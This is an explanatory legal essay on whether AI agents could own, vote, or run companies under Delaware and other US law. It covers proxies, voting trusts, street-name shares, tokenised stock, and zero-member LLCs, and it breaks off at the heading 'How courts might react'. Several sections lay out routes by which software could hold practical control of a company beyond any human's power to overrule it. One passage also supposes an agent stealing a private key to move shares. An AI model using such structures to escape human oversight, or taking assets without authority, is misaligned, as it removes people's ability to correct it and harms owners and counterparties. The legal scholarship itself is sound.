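# Can AI Agents Acquire or Exercise Control of Companies Under Existing Corporate Law?

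## Companies, owners, managers and legal persons

An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as signing, paying or trading, without a person approving each step. Businesses already use AI agents to answer customers, write advertisements and handle sales. Whether an AI agent could also acquire or run a whole company depends on corporate law, which sets the rules on who owns a company, who may act for it and who is liable for its debts.

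An AI agent cannot own a company in its own name, because only a legal person can own one and no legal system treats an AI agent as a legal person. But an agent can direct a company in several ways. A human owner can follow the agent's advice, the company's internal contract can tie decisions to the agent's output, or a person or another company can hold shares and vote them as the agent recommends. How secure these arrangements would be depends on the details of company law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Delaware's law gets the most attention because so many American businesses form their companies there.

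### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and bring or defend lawsuits. In *Autonomous Organizations*, the law professor Shawn Bayern also offers a more formal test, under which a legal person is anything that can hold even one legal right, duty or power. Different legal persons can hold different combinations of these, and the test does not depend on intelligence or moral worth.

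Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person: natural persons, who have that status because they are human, and juridical persons, which have it because the state grants it. Corporations are the usual example of juridical persons, but the law has also extended personhood to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador.

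Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate with the Secretary of State. Under section 106 of the state's corporation statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Commencement of corporate existence*, they and their successors then become "a body corporate". The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* automatically gives every corporation the power to sue, own property of any kind, borrow money, make contracts and appoint agents. A corporation can also buy and vote shares in other companies, so one company can own another, and a chain of ownership can pass through several companies before it reaches a human being.

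Legal theorists have never agreed on why a corporation should count as a person. Chesterman sets out three views. One treats the corporation as shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act together. Another treats it as a creation of the state, which the US Supreme Court described in 1819 as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". A third holds that a corporation acquires interests and an identity of its own, which the law merely acknowledges. Courts and legislatures have not had to settle the argument, because in practice the state decides which entities count as legal persons.

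The same is true of AI. Nobody can make software a legal person by filing a certificate, because no legislature has provided for one. Chesterman argues that most states could confer personhood on AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Corporations are made of people, he says, and one can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders. If an AI system were itself a legal person, its developers could build in autonomy and then disclaim the results. In his example, the manufacturer of a self-driving car that is a legal person could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Requiring the car to carry insurance would partly answer this objection. Chesterman favours requiring financial security for potential harms, but he thinks the law can do so without making AI systems legal persons. Some American states now deny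 AI systems personhood outright, while a Delaware draft bill of June 2026 proposes a company form designed for AI managers.

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in computer science it means software that acts with some independence, while in law it means someone who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, as Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Only a person can enter that legal relationship. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, an essay from about 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. She found the same position in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law that allows for "electronic agents" but leaves them out of its definition of a person.

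An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own purposes (a "frolic"). DeMott argues that the user of a program has no such defence, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Desai and Riedl describe a Canadian case consistent with her view, in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

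American courts have also refused to treat software as a person in intellectual property law. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of two patent applications that named a program, DABUS, as the sole inventor, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person. The applicant, Stephen Thaler, also lost a parallel copyright case, which the Supreme Court declined to hear, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in March. These decisions interpret patent and copyright law, so they do not settle who may hold a share or manage an LLC, but they do suggest that courts would have little sympathy for an AI system claiming to be a shareholder.

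### Who decides what in a corporation

A corporation divides power among stockholders, directors and officers. Stockholders own the shares and elect the board of directors. The board runs the company or oversees the people who do. Section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* places the business "under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Officers, such as a chief executive, do the daily work. The company's bylaws or its board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve.

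Stockholders choose and can replace the board, but they do not give it orders about ordinary business. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any or all directors with or without cause, though they usually need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. A corporation can also agree by contract with a particular stockholder not to take certain actions without that stockholder's approval, so a board can have less freedom than section 141(a) suggests.

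Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires each director to be "a natural person". This excludes both software and companies, so nobody can get around the rule by putting an AI-run company on the board.

### Who decides what in an LLC

A limited liability company, or LLC, is also a legal person. Its founders create it by filing a short certificate, and from then on it is "a separate legal entity" under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*. Its owners are called members, and its rules come mostly from a contract among them, the operating agreement, which need not be in writing.

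By default, section 18-402 of the Act leaves management to the members in proportion to their share of the profits. If three members take 60, 25 and 15 percent, the one with 60 percent decides. The agreement can put a manager in charge instead, and members and managers can delegate any or all of their powers to other persons unless the agreement forbids it.

Very little of this structure is compulsory. Under section 18-302, an LLC agreement can create members with no vote and can require an outsider's approval for its own amendment. Delaware's stated policy is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. The manager does not have to be human but must be a "person", which the statute defines to include corporations, trusts, other LLCs, governments and "any other individual or entity", without mentioning software.

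An LLC has at least one member by default. Bayern and others have argued that it can continue to exist after losing its last member, as a zero-member LLC.

### Limited liability and fiduciary duty

Limited liability means that a company's debts belong to the company. If an LLC holds $10,000 and owes a supplier $50,000, the supplier can take the $10,000 but cannot ordinarily collect the rest from the LLC's members. The Delaware rule protects managers as well as members, and corporate stockholders have similar protection. The rule covers only liability that arises "solely by reason of" someone's position, so a member who personally guarantees a loan is still liable for it. Courts can also set the protection aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", when people use a company to commit fraud or injustice.

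A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Corporate directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly. Courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who meet both duties, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*.

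An LLC's managers owe it fiduciary duties by default, but section 18-1101 allows the operating agreement to restrict or eliminate them. The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a much narrower obligation to deal honestly under the contract. An LLC may therefore have nobody who owes it fiduciary duties, whereas a working corporation always has at least one human who does.

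An AI agent cannot hold legal obligations of any kind, so it owes no fiduciary duties. Desai and Riedl want engineers to train something like loyalty into AI systems, which they find is missing from current work on aligning software with its users' wishes. Such training might well make agents behave better, but it would not create another party for a cheated investor to sue.

### Which state's law applies

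Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its directors, its officers and its owners, wherever the company does business. The doctrine is meant to spare companies from conflicting rules on matters such as who gets to vote.

In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005), the choice between Delaware and California law determined whether a stockholder could block a merger. Examen, a Delaware corporation, had agreed to merge with another company. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83 percent of one class of Examen's preferred stock and none of its common stock. Under Delaware law, all the stockholders voted together, which gave VantagePoint about 13.5 percent of the votes. A California statute that applies to some out-of-state companies doing most of their business in California would have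 required each class to vote separately, allowing VantagePoint to block the merger. The Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law, and the merger stood.

Anyone setting up an AI-run company has an incentive to form it in the most permissive state and operate in the others. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that if one jurisdiction allows companies that software controls, they will probably be able to operate elsewhere. He is probably right about who may manage the company, but the internal affairs doctrine does not cover the company's dealings with outsiders. A California customer with a claim over a contract or an injury does not have to accept Delaware law just because the company was formed there.

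### Legal control and practical control

Legal control is power over a company that a court would enforce, such as a right to vote shares or appoint managers. Practical control is the power to determine what the company does, whether or not the law recognises it. Whoever has one usually has the other, but not always.

Suppose Dana owns all of a small Delaware LLC that sells garden tools. An AI agent picks the suppliers, sets the prices and drafts the contracts. Dana signs whatever it recommends, usually without reading it. The agent has practical control for as long as she keeps signing, but Dana has all the legal control. Her signature binds the company, and if she refuses to sign, the agent has no right it could enforce in court.

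Bayern thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. He argues that one cooperating human is enough to give software functional autonomy, and that this person's formal power to change the arrangement matters little, especially if a contract restricts its use. This seems right while Dana and the agent agree. When their aims conflict, her formal power matters a great deal, because she can fire the agent, which has no power to fire her.

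Dana does have to notice that something is wrong. Kolt (2026) warns that ordinary ways of supervising an agent may fail when the agent knows more than the person it works for, has wide discretion and makes decisions too fast for anyone to follow. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. AI agents mostly act through APIs, the interfaces by which one program makes requests of another, and whoever runs the interface can restrict what it accepts. For example, Dana's bank could refuse any payment above $5,000 unless she confirms it. The agent's practical control would then depend partly on the businesses that run these interfaces.

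An owner can use AI heavily and still keep practical control of a company. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 on a $1.8 billion company that one man built with some help from his brother. He used AI tools to set up the website, generate advertisements and handle customer service. When the software misquoted prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors. Unlike Dana, who has more or less stopped managing, he was still running his company.

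Delaware law sometimes recognizes control without majority ownership. A stockholder with a third of the votes and managerial authority over the business can count as a "controlling stockholder" if the combination is "functionally equivalent" to holding a majority. But the definition applies to a "person", so it would not cover an AI agent, though it could cover a human being who votes shares on the agent's instructions.

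An AI agent could gain a firmer hold on a company than it has on Dana's by four routes:

- A person, a trust or another company could hold shares or membership interests for the agent and vote them as it directs.
- A company could go on existing without any owners, leaving the agent in charge under the operating agreement.
- People could keep their ownership of an LLC and hand its management to the agent.
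- The agent could influence the human directors of a corporation, whose seats it cannot take itself.

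## Holding, voting and transferring shares

Under Delaware law, an AI agent cannot hold, vote or transfer shares in its own name, but it can choose how a willing shareholder does all three. Delaware's corporation statute does not require ordinary shareholders to think about a vote or a trade before making it.

### Holding shares

Every Delaware corporation has a stock ledger, which lists its stockholders' names and addresses and how many shares each one holds. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the ledger is the only evidence of who may vote at a stockholders' meeting. The stockholders listed in it are called stockholders of record, or registered owners.

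Whether software could be a stockholder of record depends on the meaning of "person". The general definition in the Delaware Code's *Interpretation of Statutes* covers individuals and listed organisations such as corporations and partnerships. Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that Delaware has adopted, governs share transfers. In its opening part, the Delaware Code's *Short Title and General Matters*, the acquirer of a security is always a "person". The UCC's definition of that word, in the Delaware Code's *General Definitions and Principles of Interpretation*, has a longer list than the general definition and includes "any other legal or commercial entity".

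The argument that an AI agent with a profitable business is a "commercial entity" is weak, because Delaware's statute on electronic contracts uses the same phrase in its definition of a person and separately defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means.

Suppose Raj owns 500 shares in a small Delaware corporation and signs an instruction transferring them to "Atlas", an AI agent. The Delaware Code's *Registration* requires the corporation to register a transfer only if several conditions are met, including that the "person" seeking registration is eligible to have the shares in its name. Atlas is not a person, so the corporation can refuse. The Delaware Code's *Issue and Issuer* allows the corporation to treat Raj as the only one entitled to vote until it receives a proper request to register a transfer.

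The outcome is less clear if the corporation puts Atlas on the ledger by mistake. A court might decide that the transfer had no effect and the shares still belong to Raj, which seems more likely if Raj meant to give them to the software. Or it might treat "Atlas" as another name for whoever runs the agent, which seems more likely if that person paid for the shares. Atlas would not own the shares in either case.

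According to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, a Delaware corporation's charter can also bar designated persons or classes of persons from holding its shares, as long as the restriction is reasonable and the stockholder knows about it. A buyer who violates the restriction gets no title. A private company could presumably try to exclude investors who let AI agents vote their shares, though it would struggle to identify those investors.

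Most people who invest in listed companies do not appear on the ledger. Their shares are held in "street name", so the registered owner is a broker or, more often, the nominee of a central depository. The customer has what Article 8 calls a security entitlement. Under the Delaware Code's *Security Entitlements*, the broker must keep enough shares to cover all its customers' entitlements, and the broker's creditors generally cannot take them. The broker must also vote and transfer the shares as the customer directs.

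*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes Bayern's 2014 argument that banks could let accounts deal with one another whenever someone supplied the right passcode, without attaching any person's name to the account. Even if this would work for bank deposits, a brokerage account without a named customer would not fit Article 8, under which a security entitlement belongs to a "person" whom the broker's records identify. The broker must also agree to treat someone as its customer, and it will normally check that person's identity first.

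An AI agent can therefore benefit from shares only if a person or a company holds them. If a human nominee holds the shares, the nominee is the stockholder and the agent has no enforceable claim to them.

### Voting by proxy, agreement and trust

A corporation needs a fixed list of voters for each meeting, so its board can set a record date 10 to 60 days beforehand. Stockholders of record on that date can vote, even if they later sell their shares. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise.

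Section 212 of the Delaware Code allows a stockholder to authorise "another person or persons" to vote as a proxy, so the proxy cannot be software. The appointment lasts three years unless it provides for longer, and the stockholder can normally revoke it. To make a proxy irrevocable, the stockholder has to state that it is and give it to someone with a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the corporation, such as a lender who has taken the shares as security. An AI agent cannot have such an interest.

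The restriction is easy to work around. Dana, the owner of the garden-tool company, could appoint a friend who votes as her AI agent recommends, or let the agent fill in her own ballot online. An electronic ballot must come with information showing that the stockholder or proxy holder authorised it, but not with an explanation of how the vote was chosen. At listed companies, independent inspectors count the votes, but the statute largely confines them to the ballots, the proxies and the corporation's records, so they would have no reason to check whether Dana had read the proposals.

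A proxy leaves Dana free to change her mind. If she wants to commit herself, she can make a voting agreement with another stockholder. Section 218(c) allows two or more stockholders to agree in writing to vote their shares "in accordance with a procedure agreed upon by them". The procedure could be to ask an AI agent and vote as it recommends.

Suppose two founders each own 30 percent of a corporation and sign an agreement of this kind. If the agent recommends replacing the board and one founder refuses, the other can sue, and a court could order the reluctant founder to vote for the agent's candidates. This is about as close as an AI agent can get to legal control through shares. But the right to sue belongs to the founders, and if both dislike the recommendation, they can cancel the agreement and the agent cannot stop them. One person could probably supply both signatures by putting some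 shares in a company they own, but then nobody independent could enforce the agreement.

A voting trust is harder to escape. The stockholders transfer their shares to a trustee, who becomes the registered owner and votes the shares for as long as the trust agreement provides. The trustee must be a person or an entity with authority to act as a trustee. The agreement can contain any lawful terms, so it could presumably instruct the trustee to follow an AI agent's recommendations. This arrangement would be difficult to keep secret, because the corporation must receive a copy of the agreement and any stockholder can inspect it. The parties can also amend the agreement in writing without the agent's consent.

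Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders with enough votes to approve a decision can also act without a meeting by signing a written consent. Section 228 allows a signer to delay the consent's effect for up to 60 days, including until a specified event happens. For example, a majority stockholder could sign a consent that removes the directors if an AI agent reports that sales have fallen by a fifth. The stockholder could revoke the consent at any time before the agent makes that report.

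### Asset managers that use AI to vote

Large investors already use AI in voting, and the best-known case is JPMorgan Asset Management. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the firm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had cut all ties with ISS and Glass Lewis. These two leading proxy advisers research the proposals on corporate ballots and recommend how to vote. According to Fortune, JPMorgan would rely solely on Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, which draws on a company memo, also describes Proxy IQ as covering the firm's entire US voting process.

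The memo seems to describe Proxy IQ as a replacement for outside advisers, with people still deciding the votes. Private Banker International, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report on the memo, says that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. JPMorgan's stewardship team, which handles its dealings with the companies it invests in, remains involved. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) dates the change to the 2026 season of annual meetings, but it also relies on media reports. None of these sources confirms that any asset manager lets an AI agent decide votes alone.

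Proxy IQ's practical control depends on how often the portfolio managers overrule it. If they almost never do, the people who configure the software have a great deal of influence over American companies, and a mistake in its analysis could affect hundreds of votes at once. Little has changed legally, because an investor who follows a program on every ballot does not make the program a stockholder, just as an investor who always followed ISS did not make ISS one.

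### Contracts that software makes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model state law, in 1999 to settle whether computers could make binding contracts for their users. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing.

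The official comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when inventory runs low. The supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment. Nobody at either company reviews the transaction, but it binds both companies. The drafters reasoned, much as DeMott does, that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

In the comments, they anticipated that this might change as programs learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, acting "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The most natural interpretation is that modern AI agents count as electronic agents, so their users are still bound. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes the view that the act already applies to AI agents that shop for people.

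Similarly, under the U.S. Code, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. The provision does not itself establish that attribution. Delaware's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which one can prove in any manner, such as by showing that a password or other security procedure worked.

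Agency law can also supply the link, though it fits software imperfectly. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes its principal wants it to act, according to the Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Applying this test to a program means deciding what the program believes and whether that belief is reasonable. Apparent authority avoids this problem because it depends on what the third party reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct. If Dana has paid for every order her AI agent placed over the past year, her supplier can reasonably believe she has authorised the next one too.

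*Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) describes a more ambitious argument, that software must become an agent in the legal sense before it can bind anyone. This is hard to reconcile with American law, which treats programs as tools but still binds their users. Desai and Riedl also think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They prefer to use it as a list of problems engineers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority.

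Courts have said little about AI agents and nothing decisive about AI agents that trade shares. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The law firm Jones Walker notes that this was a simple consumer dispute and that the decision does not bind American courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. The decision raises the possibility that a firm supplying an AI trading agent could be liable alongside the customer who uses it.

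It may be harder to identify the responsible person than to state the rule. Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical protocols AI agents use can show that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering AI agents and linking each one to an identified legal person.

### Trades in shares

Share trades mostly fall outside the electronic transactions statute. Delaware's version does not apply to a transaction to the extent that Article 8 or the General Corporation Law governs it. The drafters excluded Article 8 because its revision had already dealt with electronic transactions.

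Under Article 8, an instruction to transfer shares in a brokerage account is effective if it comes from the customer or from a person with power under agency law to act for the customer. It is also effective if the customer later approves it or has lost the right to object. An AI agent is not a person with power under agency law, so its instruction is effective only if it counts as the customer's own or the customer cannot disown it. A customer who gave the agent a login and kept the profits from its earlier trades would struggle to argue that its latest trade was unauthorised.

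Signatures could be a problem because the UCC defines signing as acting with "present intent to authenticate or adopt a record", and it is not obvious whose intent counts when a program signs while its user is asleep. But Article 8 does not require a signature. A broker and a customer can agree on any mechanism for sending instructions, including an API.

If an AI agent instead breaks into an account, its instructions are ineffective. A broker that transfers shares because of them must restore the customer's position or pay damages.

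Users have less protection from their own agent's mistakes. The electronic transactions statute sometimes lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It has no matching rule for errors by the individual's own agent, and it would not cover most share trades. If Dana tells her AI agent to buy 100 shares and it buys 1,000, she will probably have to pay for all of them. She could sell the extra 900, but she would bear any loss unless she could recover it from the agent's supplier.

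### Tokenised shares and private keys

A tokenised share is a share represented by an entry on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. Whoever has the entry's private key, a secret string of characters, can transfer the entry. An AI agent can store and use a private key without opening an account. If holding the key gave title to the share, an agent could come close to owning stock in practice.

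Delaware permits corporations to keep their stock ledgers on "distributed electronic networks", which include blockchains. The ledger must still contain stockholders' names and addresses, and the corporation must be able to produce a legible list of them. Someone must therefore link each blockchain address to a named person, who is the stockholder of record. Holding the private key to a blockchain address gives practical control of the share but does not make the holder its owner.

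Suppose an AI agent steals Dana's key and moves her tokenised shares to another address. Only the registered owner, or someone with power to act for her, can give a valid instruction to transfer shares that have no paper certificate. The agent had no such power, so Dana has not validly transferred anything. If the corporation registers the transfer anyway, it must give her equivalent shares and any dividends she missed. She might not get the original shares back, because Article 8 protects some buyers who pay for shares without knowing about a rival claim. If Dana had given the agent the key and told it to trade, she would be in much the same position as someone who had shared a brokerage login.

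Article 8 recognises a kind of control separate from registration. A corporation can agree to follow a purchaser's instructions about certain shares without further consent from the registered owner. Lenders can use such an agreement to make sure they can sell shares pledged to them. A purchaser has to be a person, so Dana could grant this power to a bank or an LLC but not to a program.

Some tokens represent a claim on a company that holds the shares, rather than the shares themselves. The token owner's rights depend on the contract with that company and might not include voting.

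A harder case is an agent that has a private key but no identifiable operator. Fagan treats AI agents as property and asks who should own them and their income when nobody can trace their owners. He proposes that an agent on a server that only one person uses should belong to that person, and that an agent on a large commercial cloud service should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions.

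Fagan's rules would settle who owns the software, but not necessarily who owns its shares. If the stock ledger names Raj, a stranger who captures the agent gets the key to Raj's shares but has no better title to them than a thief would. If the name on the ledger is invented, the corporation cannot find the stockholder and may reasonably refuse to count the shares' votes until a real person comes forward.

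### An example: 1,000 shares

Suppose Dana opens a brokerage account in her own name, deposits $20,000 and gives her AI agent the login. She tells it to invest the money and vote the shares sensibly. The agent buys 1,000 shares of a listed Delaware corporation at $20 each, votes them at the annual meeting and later sells them for $23 each. The shares are held in street name throughout.

| Step | What the agent does | Who owns the shares |
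|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Orders 1,000 shares through the broker's API | The seller, until the trade settles |
| 3 March | Nothing; the broker credits Dana's account | Dana, through her security entitlement; the depository's nominee is the registered owner |
| 16 March (record date) | Nothing | Dana, with the nominee still on the ledger |
| 20 April | Reads the proposals and sends voting instructions to the broker | Dana, who has the right to direct the vote |
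| 30 April (annual meeting) | Nothing; the shares count as the agent instructed | Dana |
| 11 May | Orders the sale of all 1,000 shares | Dana, until the trade settles |
| 12 May | Nothing; the broker credits $23,000 to the account | The buyer; the money belongs to Dana |

The agent makes every decision here but never owns any shares or money. Dana makes a $3,000 profit before fees and tax, and she would have borne any loss.

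If the agent instead sells on 1 April, after the record date, the buyer owns the shares on the day of the meeting, but Dana's side of the trade normally keeps the right to vote them. The agent could then influence an election at a company in which Dana no longer has a financial stake. Human investors can do the same, but an agent that trades constantly could be in this position much more often.

Dana can end the arrangement by changing her password. The broker can also end it if its terms prohibit customers from sharing logins or if it decides to block automated orders. The agent's votes on 1,000 shares in a large company would hardly matter. But if many customers gave the same agent their logins, it could direct a significant block of votes, and federal rules on disclosing large holdings might apply to the people behind it.

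## Limited liability companies with no members

In the arrangements described so far, a person or a company always owned the shares and could stop the AI agent from controlling them. Shawn Bayern has proposed an LLC with no owner. It would continue to exist after its last member left, and its operating agreement would leave software in charge. Nobody inside the company would then have the power to overrule the software.

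Bayern introduced the zero-member LLC in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He started from Bitcoin, a digital currency that anyone with the right private key can spend without going through a bank. The software behind a network of vending machines could collect bitcoins and spend them on new stock, with no account in any person's name. But a private key does not let software sign a lease or sue a supplier, both of which an LLC can do.

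### Bayern's four steps

The technique relies on the freedom to put almost anything in an operating agreement. A contract can make people's rights depend on a program's output, as long as a court can verify that output. Some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates, and the result is enforceable even if none of the owners understands the calculation. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues extend this reasoning from payments to everything a company does. Bayern writes in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021) that even a dog could control an LLC if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

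Suppose Dana wants her AI agent to run her garden-tool business permanently. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. Dana forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the AI agent determines.
3. She transfers to the LLC the computers that run the agent and any intellectual property in its software.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

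The LLC now owns the agent, and the agent decides what the LLC does. Customers and suppliers deal with the LLC. Bayern concedes in his book that a robot formally cannot buy a house, but he argues that an LLC can buy one when the robot decides it should, with much the same practical effect.

Bayern and colleagues have in mind founders with perhaps a clearer motive than Dana, who gives away a profitable business. One such founder wants to preserve copies of web pages forever and does not trust future managers to keep doing it. They also give the example of a cloud-storage service that takes payments from customers, rents space from larger providers and follows fixed rules throughout.

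Neither example needs advanced AI, but the software must be able to respond to lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant that fails to appear. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance who would have power only to defend the LLC. The state could still regulate the LLC, sue it or seek its dissolution.

Other kinds of company are less suitable for control by an AI agent. A Delaware corporation needs human directors. Fagan notes that the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, lets shareholders eliminate the board if they all agree, but they then keep control. He doubts that a partnership could lawfully continue without partners, since partnerships have historically been associations of two or more persons.

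The first three steps use ordinary powers that every LLC has. The dispute is mostly about whether the LLC can survive Dana's withdrawal.

### Whether the LLC must dissolve

More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on the *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), another model statute from the commissioners who wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If Dana cannot avoid this rule, her LLC has about three months before it must start winding up, which means settling its debts and distributing whatever is left.

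Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override the 90-day rule because it is only a default. The act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC but not the 90-day rule. The official comment to a 2013 revision also supports this reading, describing the grounds for dissolution as defaults except where a court or a state agency orders dissolution. In a footnote, Fagan draws the same inference from the list, reasoning that the drafters would have included the 90-day rule if they had wanted to prohibit permanently memberless LLCs.

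Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who set out his objections in blog posts in 2017 and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). In the blog posts, he argued that an operating agreement cannot govern when an LLC must dissolve, because the uniform act does not explicitly authorise it to. Bayern replies that no explicit authorisation is needed, because the act lets operating agreements govern an LLC's activities in general and then lists the exceptions. Bayern seems to be right, at least in states that have adopted the act without relevant changes.

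New York's statute is harder to interpret. Its general rule is that an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members". It makes an exception if the last member's legal representative continues the LLC and brings in a new member within "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern nonetheless reads this as explicit permission for an LLC to exist without members for as long as its agreement allows.

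Section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC Act works similarly. The LLC avoids dissolution if a new member joins within 90 days after the last member leaves, or within another period set by the LLC agreement. The new membership is backdated to the day the last member left.

Suppose Dana's operating agreement allows 500 years to find a new member after she leaves. A court could enforce the agreement as written and let the LLC continue without members until the period ends. Or it could decide that the period does not apply when nobody intends to find a new member, and that the LLC dissolved on the day Dana left. The New York and Delaware statutes let her choose the length of the period, but they do not clearly let her abandon the search.

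Bayern also replies that dissolution does not end an LLC immediately. A dissolved LLC can still hold property and bring lawsuits while it winds up. Winding up can take years, and people who are not members can carry it out. He suggests that an algorithm could control the LLC during this time too.

This would leave the agent in a much weaker position, because winding up is meant to close the business. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far a company could make new contracts while winding up, and that their approach would indefinitely extend a legal condition meant to be temporary. An LLC that ordered new garden tools every spring would have trouble convincing a court that it was winding up.

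### Whether an LLC needs members by definition

New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", whatever its operating agreement provides. He also points out that the statutes give management to members or managers, which suggests the legislatures expected somebody to fill those roles. He reads New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that human beings were supposed to have ultimate control.

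Bayern answers that definitions should not override the rules they introduce. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute describes an LLC that survives for a time without members. If the definition does not rule out 180 days without a member, it cannot determine how long an LLC may go without one. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so an LLC with no members can meet the definition. Despite the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

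He also shows that several legislatures have knowingly allowed LLCs without members. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members and, by his reading, sets no default time limit for replacing the last member. North Carolina dropped a requirement that an LLC start with at least one member. The drafters of the uniform act deliberately allowed "shelf LLCs", which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

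These examples show that a memberless LLC is not a contradiction in terms. They are weaker evidence that one can last forever, because in both cases the lack of members is expected to be temporary. A shelf LLC is expected to gain its first member, and a business whose owner has died is expected to pass to an heir. Bayern accepts that a shelf LLC is different from an autonomous company, but he says that most of Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both.

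### An agreement that nobody is party to

The uniform act defines an operating agreement as the agreement "of all the members". After Dana withdraws, the company has no members, so one could argue that it no longer has an operating agreement. If that is correct, the agent's decisions lose their legal force as soon as Dana leaves.

Bayern does not discuss the objection in quite this form, but he notes that Minnesota's LLC statute provides for an operating agreement for a company that has no members yet. This is the start of an answer, because if an agreement can exist before the first member joins, it is not obvious why it should lapse when the last one leaves.

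Another answer is that the LLC itself remains a party if it entered into the agreement alongside its founder, a possibility Bayern and colleagues mention. The LLC's signature could be essential in New York. The law firm SGR Law (2025) reports that a New York appellate court held in *Wythe Berry LLC v. Goldman* (2024), and again in February 2025, that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that has not signed it. Those cases involved disputes at companies with human members, but under the same rule, an agreement signed only by the founder would bind nobody after the founder left. Delaware's statute binds an LLC to its operating agreement whether or not the LLC signs it.

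Enforcing the agreement would still be a problem. Suppose it prohibits Dana's agent from spending more than $50,000 a month, and the agent spends $80,000. In an ordinary LLC, a member could sue. Here only the LLC could sue, and the agent controls whether it does. The limits a founder writes into the agreement would therefore depend mostly on the software complying with them.

The law professor Lauren Scholz has raised the separate concern that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern responds that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that a founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. His response is stronger for the cloud-storage service, which follows fixed rules, than for a modern AI agent whose decisions even its developers cannot predict. But a court would only need to establish afterwards what the agent decided, not predict it.

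### How courts might react

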